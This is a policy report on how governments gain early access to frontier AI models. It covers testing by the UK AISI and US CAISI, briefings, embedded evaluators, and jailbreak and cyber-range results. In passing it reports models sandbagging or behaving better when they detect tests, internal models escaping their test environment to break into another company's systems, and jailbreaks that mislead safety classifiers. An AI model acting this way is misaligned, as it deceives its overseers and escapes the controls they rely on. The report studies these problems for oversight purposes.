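# How governments learn about frontier AI models before they act: early access, briefings and joint programmes

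## What officials do not know about frontier models, and how they can find out

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are trained by a small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which this report calls developers. Since 2023 some governments have arranged to learn about new models before the public does. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which says its mission is to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". The US Commerce Department has a counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. Developers also brief officials in private, and some work with government laboratories on particular dangers.

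Officials want these arrangements to reveal dangerous abilities early. Developers also hope that a government that knows their models well will not act against them without notice. The US government weakened that hope in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that government testers had examined before release.

Officials face what economists call an information asymmetry, in which one party knows things that matter to another and the other cannot check them. For example, the owner of a house may know that the cellar floods every winter, while a buyer who visits in July sees a dry floor. The buyer can send a surveyor, who will find some of what the owner knows, depending on how long the survey lasts and which doors the owner unlocks. Officials looking at a frontier model are in roughly the buyer's position, except that the model keeps changing after they examine it and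 even its developer does not know everything about it.

### What developers know

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit and drew on more than 100 experts, lists information asymmetries as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model scored in internal tests. They disclose only part of this, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but withholding information can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot rebuild a model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is in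 private hands, and most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

Officials may not know what a model can do or when it will be released. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer chooses the release date, who gets the model first and how long outside testers may have it. Some outside reviewers have had no time with a model before its release, some have had less than a week, and others have had more than 20 working days. An official who does not know the release date cannot tell whether a minister needs to hear about a worrying result tonight or next month.

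Some models are used only inside the companies that develop them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that a public release reveals information about a model even without the developer's cooperation, because users complain, researchers test it and rivals make comparisons, while internal use produces no such signals. Yet the internal version may be riskier. Companies often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. Bengio and colleagues add that the leading companies' internal systems are more capable than the ones they sell. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to start an inquiry but can compel that information only through an inquiry. Their example is a US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would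 let regulators demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a company, but only if they already knew which company to ask.

### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

How well a model resists misuse is harder to convey to an outsider than how capable it is. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the user's request and the model's answer and block what they flag as dangerous. The developer also monitors records of use for signs of abuse and can shut an account. Training, classifiers and monitoring together make up the model's safeguards.

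A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to defeat safety training. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of dangerous tasks, while a narrow one works on only a few. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it believes no developer can currently stop every jailbreak. It aimed instead to keep easily found jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and catch successful attacks through monitoring, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that one may hold if another fails.

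An official learns little from hearing only that someone has jailbroken a model. The official also needs to know which tasks the method unlocks, how much skill and time it took, whether monitoring would have caught it, and whether an older model already on sale would have given the same help without a jailbreak. The developer is far better placed to answer these questions, but also has the most to lose from the answers.

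Failed attacks are also weak evidence that a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) can find nothing wrong with a system that has serious flaws, especially if the team had little access or money. Flaws do turn up in products on public sale. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their guardrails.

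Officials want to know some things that nobody knows, including the developers, so even full disclosure by developers would leave gaps. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates upstream information, which the developer holds about how it built and tested a model, from downstream information about what happens when people use it. Downstream information sits with the businesses and agencies that deploy the tools, and often no one collects it.

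### What governments know

Developers also lack knowledge that governments have. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal framework, lists government assets that no company can replicate: classified intelligence, expertise in cyber defence and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, and secure computing environments. OpenAI has its own interests in how Washington regulates it, but the list is hard to dispute. A developer can measure whether its model writes working attack code, but it knows much less about which hostile groups want such code and what they already have. Checking whether a model reveals weapons secrets is harder still, because the company may not be allowed to know those secrets.

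Government testers also have their own reasons for secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) observe in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to protect their test questions just as developers protect their systems. If the questions reach the developer, they can end up in the training data, and a good score then means little.

Developers know least about what the government intends. They may not know which findings would lead to action, which office would decide or under what law. The government's testers may not know either, since government offices do not tell each other everything. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report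 described this as a threat to the centre's independence. The request is also relevant here because the White House may not know what a testing body has learned, and a developer on good terms with the testers may have no insight into the people who would sign an order.

### The channels, and what each can show

Pre-deployment access lets a government body test a model before its public release instead of taking the developer's word. Officials can set the model their own tasks and attack its safeguards. They learn much less about how the company uses the model internally, or whether its monitoring works. Where access is voluntary, the developer can also withdraw it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies.

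A briefing is quicker and can cover more. Executives can tell officials about a model still in training, a planned release or an internal accident, none of which a tester with access to a finished model would come across. But the developer chooses what to say and whom to tell, and officials can check little of it. The Tech Policy Press commentary objects that a system that depends on whom a chief executive wishes to brief should not be called a safety regime. Briefings have also left gaps. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that policymakers had limited visibility into recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

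Joint research suits problems that need knowledge from both sides, such as a government's knowledge of a weapon and a developer's knowledge of its model. Over months of working together, officials and engineers also learn how the other side thinks, which they cannot learn from a test report. But the parties agree on the subject in advance, so a project on one kind of weapon will not teach officials about cyberattacks. It also gives the developer no assurance about what other parts of government will do.

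Placing staff inside the developer gives the deepest access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators get roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors have long worked this way in US nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. When the paper was written, there had been two trials in AI. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.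 The team could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Neither trial put a government official inside a company. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators take concerns first to a responsible executive, then to the board or a similar body, and to a government only if a serious concern remained unresolved. Officials would then hear only about the worst problems, and they would hear late. Arrangements for private evaluators are also still developing. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. OpenAI has also proposed that AI researchers and engineers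 work temporarily in government, which would give officials expertise but no right to see a particular model.

Legal reporting duties do not depend on goodwill, but Kwon and Casper note that California's and New York's laws require confidential summaries of risk, not the test data behind them.

A customer, rival, security researcher or employee can tip off the government about something they have found, without the developer's cooperation. The June 2026 order against Anthropic reportedly followed such a tip. According to RANE (2026), Amazon had shared a report on a jailbreak with the administration. A tip can expose what a developer has missed or kept to itself, but it arrives without context. It shows that one method worked once, and officials then have to find out how much that matters, possibly without asking the developer, the only party that could tell them quickly.

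### Why a test can mislead

Of these channels, governments have relied most on testing before release. How far a test result can be trusted, however solid it looks, depends on details that seldom reach the ministers who read the summary.

One thing officials do not know is how hard the testers tried. Getting a model to show its full ability, which evaluators call capability elicitation, takes work. AISI lists methods such as building the model into an agent scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated rounds of work, or having several copies criticise one another's answers. Testers who skip such steps may badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could get from the same model.

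Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on the same tasks with larger budgets, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It measured ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. No model AISI tried completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens.

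A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a current frontier model, on simulated networks with a budget of 100 million tokens, performance was still improving at the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, conclude that tests with a fixed budget can understate ability by more as models advance, because newer models make better use of extra computation. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because a model cannot check a medical answer the way it can run a piece of code. The effect is large for cyberattacks, which are among the dangers governments worry about most. Long runs take time as well as money, so a tester who has the model for only a few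 days will tend to understate its ability even more.

The model that testers receive may also differ from the one the public gets. After handing over a test version, a developer can train the model further, alter the classifiers in the last week before launch, or later connect the model to new tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a judgement on a frontier system at a single moment, such as just before release, can quickly become outdated or incomplete. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some dangers arise long before there is a final version to test, and that no examination of the finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is preparing to do embedded evaluation itself.

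Another complication is that some models can tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better when they detect a test. Apollo Research warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless during testing and act differently afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that more models can now tell tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed on tests, which is known as sandbagging.

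A model can look more capable than it is, for instance by using a shortcut to reach the right answers on a multiple-choice test, but most of the problems above tend to make officials underestimate the danger. If government testers get a model to carry out an attack, officials have firm evidence that it can do so. A failed attempt shows only what those testers could manage with that version in the time they had. If the report leaves out the time and budget, officials may take the failure as evidence that the model is safe.

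### Acting without enough evidence

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act on thin evidence, they may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm they feared may come first. Models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether acting too early or waiting too long is worse. They report that several jurisdictions have introduced safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but too recently for anyone to say how useful the information will be.

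Their own figures show how quickly such evidence goes out of date. In February 2026 they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Within months, AISI reported its 14-hour estimate for cyber tasks. The two numbers measure different work by different methods, so they can't be compared directly, but an official who had planned around half an hour would have been relying on an outdated estimate by the summer.

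### Two kinds of surprise

Officials are surprised by unexpected model behaviour or the failure of safeguards they trusted, and developers by unforeseen government orders or formal requests. Closer contact between governments and developers may not prevent both kinds of surprise, though its advocates tend to speak as if it would. An agency can learn a great deal about a model from a week of testing without the developer learning anything about what the agency's superiors consider intolerable. Early knowledge could also make sudden action more likely, since officials cannot act on a danger they have never heard of. But an official who has seen a model's ordinary weaknesses for months is less likely to mistake one for an emergency.

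Three facts help to tell these situations apart. The first is how long officials had access before release, measured from the day a government body could first use the model to the day the public could. Even a detailed briefing does not count as access, and a long period with an early version may be less useful than a short one with the released version.

The warning time runs from when a government first tells a developer of a concern about the developer's own model to when the government issues a binding order or formal request. General remarks about the risks of AI do not count. If the developer first learns of the concern from the order, the warning time is zero, even if officials had worried about it privately for weeks.

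Written grounds matter because a developer can use them to try to reproduce the finding, correct the flaw or contest the claim, and a court or legislature can later judge whether the reasons were good. All of this is much harder when the government explains its grounds only in conversation. A written order does not always include its grounds. The letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 cited national security authorities but, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of the concern.

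## Britain's AI Security Institute: voluntary access from 2023 to 2026

Britain announced its institute (AISI) in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park. Sunak had said in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. AISI wrote in 2024 that 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, had agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations.

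AISI took this to include unreleased models. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* set out a plan to assess new models before and after deployment. The developers had agreed to something vaguer, since the summit's public statements did not specify a list of models, a number of days or a level of access, and were not legally binding.

The vagueness caused trouble within months. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Access improved later that year. By October, the institute had carried out several pre-deployment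 tests and begun joint testing with its American counterpart, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

The next dispute concerned Google, one of 16 companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to assess their models' risks before deployment, consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and explain publicly how, if at all, governments took part. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its commitments on early testing and openness.

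Google told Time in a statement that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers rigorously checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. The statement gave no date for AISI's checks, although the parliamentarians were complaining about the timing. They also had little to hold Google to, because a company that promises to consider outside testing "as appropriate" can release a model first and still argue that it has kept the promise.

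### What a test involves

AISI tries to pick models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It then needs the developer to provide a version of the model. To measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, testers want a version with the safeguards switched off. Otherwise they have to spend time breaking the safeguards, and they can't be sure whether a refusal reflects inability or good training. To test the safeguards themselves, they need a version with all of them switched on.

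In 2024 AISI listed four areas of work: misuse, mainly for chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks; effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs; models' ability to act autonomously; and the strength of safeguards. It has since tested the safeguards on several models, including Claude Fable 5, one of two models that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw in June 2026.

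The tests that take the least work are automated. The model answers a large set of questions, and a second model marks the answers against a guide written by specialists. Experts may then spend time with the model, walking it through the steps of a particular crime or giving it a broad goal to see how far it gets. The slowest method is an uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. This method comes closest to what officials want to know, because a model that repeats textbook facts may add nothing to what a criminal could already find.

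AISI arranged these methods in three tiers, with worrying results in one tier triggering the next:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests add manual work, such as new ways of attacking the safeguards, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, can take several weeks.

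Developers have often allowed less time than that. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled by miclchen with the help of an AI model and some spot checks, lists the testing periods they have disclosed. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, seven days before its launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". Testing of Claude Opus 4.5 that November lasted eight days and began 11 days before launch. AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, while the American institute had a week. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

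Three working days are enough for the automated tier and little else. AISI wrote its timetable in 2024 and has probably become faster since, and a team that tested the previous model in a series already knows where to look. But the tiered design only works if there is time to escalate. If an automated test finds something alarming on the third day, experts will have to investigate it after the model's public release, unless the developer agrees to wait.

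The developer sees the findings and can use them to repair its safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that, within government, AISI's work feeds into coordination with national security experts, including those at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* says that the institute cannot publish every result because many contain sensitive material, and that it never endorses a model as safe. The institute says its tests give governments a basis to decide "if, when and how to intervene".

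AISI has no legal power to demand a model or hold back a release, and Britain has no dedicated AI law under which ministers could do so on its advice. In 2024, AISI described it as a long-term ambition to define in advance which test results would count as crossing a danger threshold. Such a list would help developers as well as ministers.

### The simulated company networks

AISI's cyber tests are the best-documented part of its work. The early ones were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a computer system's weaknesses to find a piece of hidden text. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about 10 percent of the time in early 2024 and half the time by 2025. No model completed any expert-level exercises before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of them.

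These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives its record as 3 successes in 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps completed. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside. The model also failed to finish a second range,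 Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

A newer checkpoint of the model, meaning a version saved later in its development, soon overcame this failure. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that AISI saw these skills increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, which would make them hard for a developer to leave out.

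AISI was also running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the two new models then exceeded that trend too. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's standard set every time, even on a small computing budget, so AISI could no longer use the set to measure the limit of the model's ability.

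In response, the institute spent five months building a range called Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC helped to review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate user account systems for the office, administrators and researchers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the model to find. The model began on a machine connected to the network, without a password for it, and had to obtain the credentials of the chief administrator of the research systems. It received no help beyond that objective.

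AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier cyber ranges.

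This does not prove that the models could break into any company. The safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, one of Windows' built-in protections was disabled for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The most awkward flaw was a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and skip the outer machines they were meant to break into first. They still had to defeat the hardened systems behind those machines. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the newer models do seem more capable, even if the result overstates what they can do. AISI also thought that a larger budget or a human guide might have produced better results.

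| Model | Range | Successful runs | When AISI tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | After the April 7 announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | After the April 7 announcement |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | After release |
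| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Before release |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before OpenAI launched it. British officials could have known that the model had beaten their hardest range before anyone could buy it. OpenAI went ahead with the launch and rated the model "Critical", its highest rating for cyber danger. AISI said its results supported that rating. The NCSC responded with advice, urging organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. Neither side seems to have surprised the other, but the technology did surprise AISI. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

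### Washington asks to go first

On September 24, 2026, seven weeks before those runs, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. Kelly understood the request to cover three models that the companies had launched two days earlier: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

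An unnamed senior official gave the public explanation in Politico's story, which is quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and added that the companies were American and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. That policy can't have been in place in 2024, when the American and British institutes were testing models together. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

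Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. It was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible". De Zoete publicly acknowledged that the institute had not received the model.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to a request for comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was meanwhile preparing to push for tougher AI security and for international regulation.

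The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is the strongest evidence that access resumed, at least for OpenAI's models. It is not publicly known whether American agencies saw that model first. There is no public confirmation that AISI later received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 or had its successors before release. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, it said only that it expected to test models from other developers in future.

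### How much voluntary access is worth

Speed is the easiest advantage to show. Britain had a working arrangement within about a year of Bletchley without passing a law, and AISI could change its tests as fast as the models changed. A statute written in 2023 might well have required capture-the-flag exercises that the best models now finish easily.

Trust has given AISI access that would be difficult to require by statute. Anthropic supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview after the first report had appeared, and OpenAI provided an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off. A developer that expected every bad result to end in a penalty would have reason to hand over the minimum and to argue about what counts as a model. AISI's work also has technical depth, but this comes as much from the expertise of its own staff, SpecterOps and the NCSC as from the developers' goodwill, and Britain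 would need that expertise under any system.

However, the developers set the timetable, and three working days with Opus 4.6 is very little for what Bloomberg has called the best-funded government AI body in the world. The Gemini dispute showed how hard it is even to establish that a promise has been broken. In September, another government interrupted the promised access with a request. That government was not a party to the promises and had itself tested models alongside AISI, and nobody had to give Britain notice or written reasons.

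A British law would have solved only some of this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would have given the Gemini complaint a legal basis and could have set a minimum number of days for testing. The law would have had less effect on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. If a White House request conflicted with British law, an American company would probably follow the White House and delay its British launch. To prevent that, Britain needs a commitment from Washington more than it needs new powers over developers, and none has been made public.

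Losing access also matters more than it did in 2025. When a developer skipped early testing of an ordinary product, AISI could still examine it after release, a few weeks late. Developers now sometimes release the models with the most dangerous cyber abilities only to a list of approved organisations. If AISI is excluded from both early testing and the list, it cannot catch up by examining the model after release.

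## The US testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

American testing began in cooperation with Britain, and the White House broke with that approach in September 2026 when it asked to see new models before Britain did. On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with Britain's AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Within two months the two institutes were testing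 a model together.

### The joint tests of 2024

The model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on October 22, 2024. Before the release, the two teams had access to it for a limited period, ran separate tests and gave Anthropic their findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a public summary that appeared four weeks after the release, covers the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards.

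For practical tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent that worked in a loop (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A program sent the model its task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model proposed a command, and the program ran it in an isolated computing environment and added the result to the record. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. Staff first ran a small set of tasks to find and fix faults in their set-up that might be holding the model back, then ran the full tests. They put older models through the same tests, since a new model adds little danger if it can do no more than the ones already on sale.

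The institutes tested OpenAI's o1, released on December 5, in much the same way, but did not test its safeguards. The scores below come from the Sonnet summary and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other model" means the highest score among the existing models that the testers ran for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
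|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the machine-learning test, 100 percent is the best improvement people had achieved. Some of the gaps in the table are small enough to be noise. The clearest new ability was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that none of the other models could.

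The scores also depended heavily on the testers. In November the upgraded Sonnet scored 36 percent on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, the highest of the four models compared. In December AISI compared o1 with the same four models, and the best of the four scored 46 percent. Models already on sale are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so AISI had probably changed how it ran or scored the tasks. The version of o1 that the testers received kept making errors when it used tools, and staff had to add simple ways for it to recover. NIST warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher.

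The American team tested biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet did much worse than human experts on every kind of question tested except table reading. With specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI withheld its own biology findings on both models.

The American team attacked Sonnet's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. AISI also used some private methods and found that attackers could routinely get past the safeguards. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model, and no official is known to have objected to the release. This is probably because the model's abilities were modest by later standards, but the response still contrasts sharply with that of June 2026, when a report of a jailbreak reportedly led to an order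 against the same company.

The institutes also did not offer a verdict on the release. They wrote that readers should not take the results as a sign that any system was safe or appropriate to release. A minister would have had to judge from the scores whether there was cause for concern.

Other parts of government got a closer look at o1 by helping to test it. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped with the cyber tests. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security sent biologists and other experts for the biology tests. Some of the agencies that later competed with CAISI for this work had therefore been helping it since 2024.

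### Flaws found and repaired in 2025

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported fears of heavy staff cuts at the institute. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June. The Department of Commerce told it to develop tests with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, among others, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

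Technical work with the developers continued throughout. The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. It found two previously unreported security flaws. At first the team thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a method of hijacking the AI model itself, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

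Over the same months, AISI was working with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met roughly once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to product changes and others to further training of the classifiers. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that ordinary monitoring would probably have caught the attacker.

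Anthropic gave US and UK government testers several early versions of its classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the testers found ways to disguise harmful requests and to mislead the classifiers about what they were reading. It patched some of these weaknesses. One universal jailbreak pointed to a fault in the whole design, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of patching that one weakness. The testers had unusually good access for outsiders. Anthropic let them see the classifiers' scores, gave them documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about, and supplied versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day.

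This is the best evidence so far that quiet engagement can solve a problem before anyone in government considers issuing an order. It worked because the testers could speak directly to engineers who had the means and authority to fix the fault, without anyone having to explain the jailbreak to senior officials. The testers also gave the engineers enough detail to reproduce it.

However, most of the detail comes from the companies, which chose the examples and did not publish a list of flaws that took months to fix or that remain open. CAISI vouched for the accounts only in general terms, writing in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that its research had led to "concrete security improvements". The ChatGPT Agent flaws were in a product that people were already using, so pre-deployment access had not been enough to find them in time. There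 is also no sign that any official was considering action against either company in 2025, so these cases do not show whether a one-day repair would satisfy an official who already wanted to act.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. The cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials in April.

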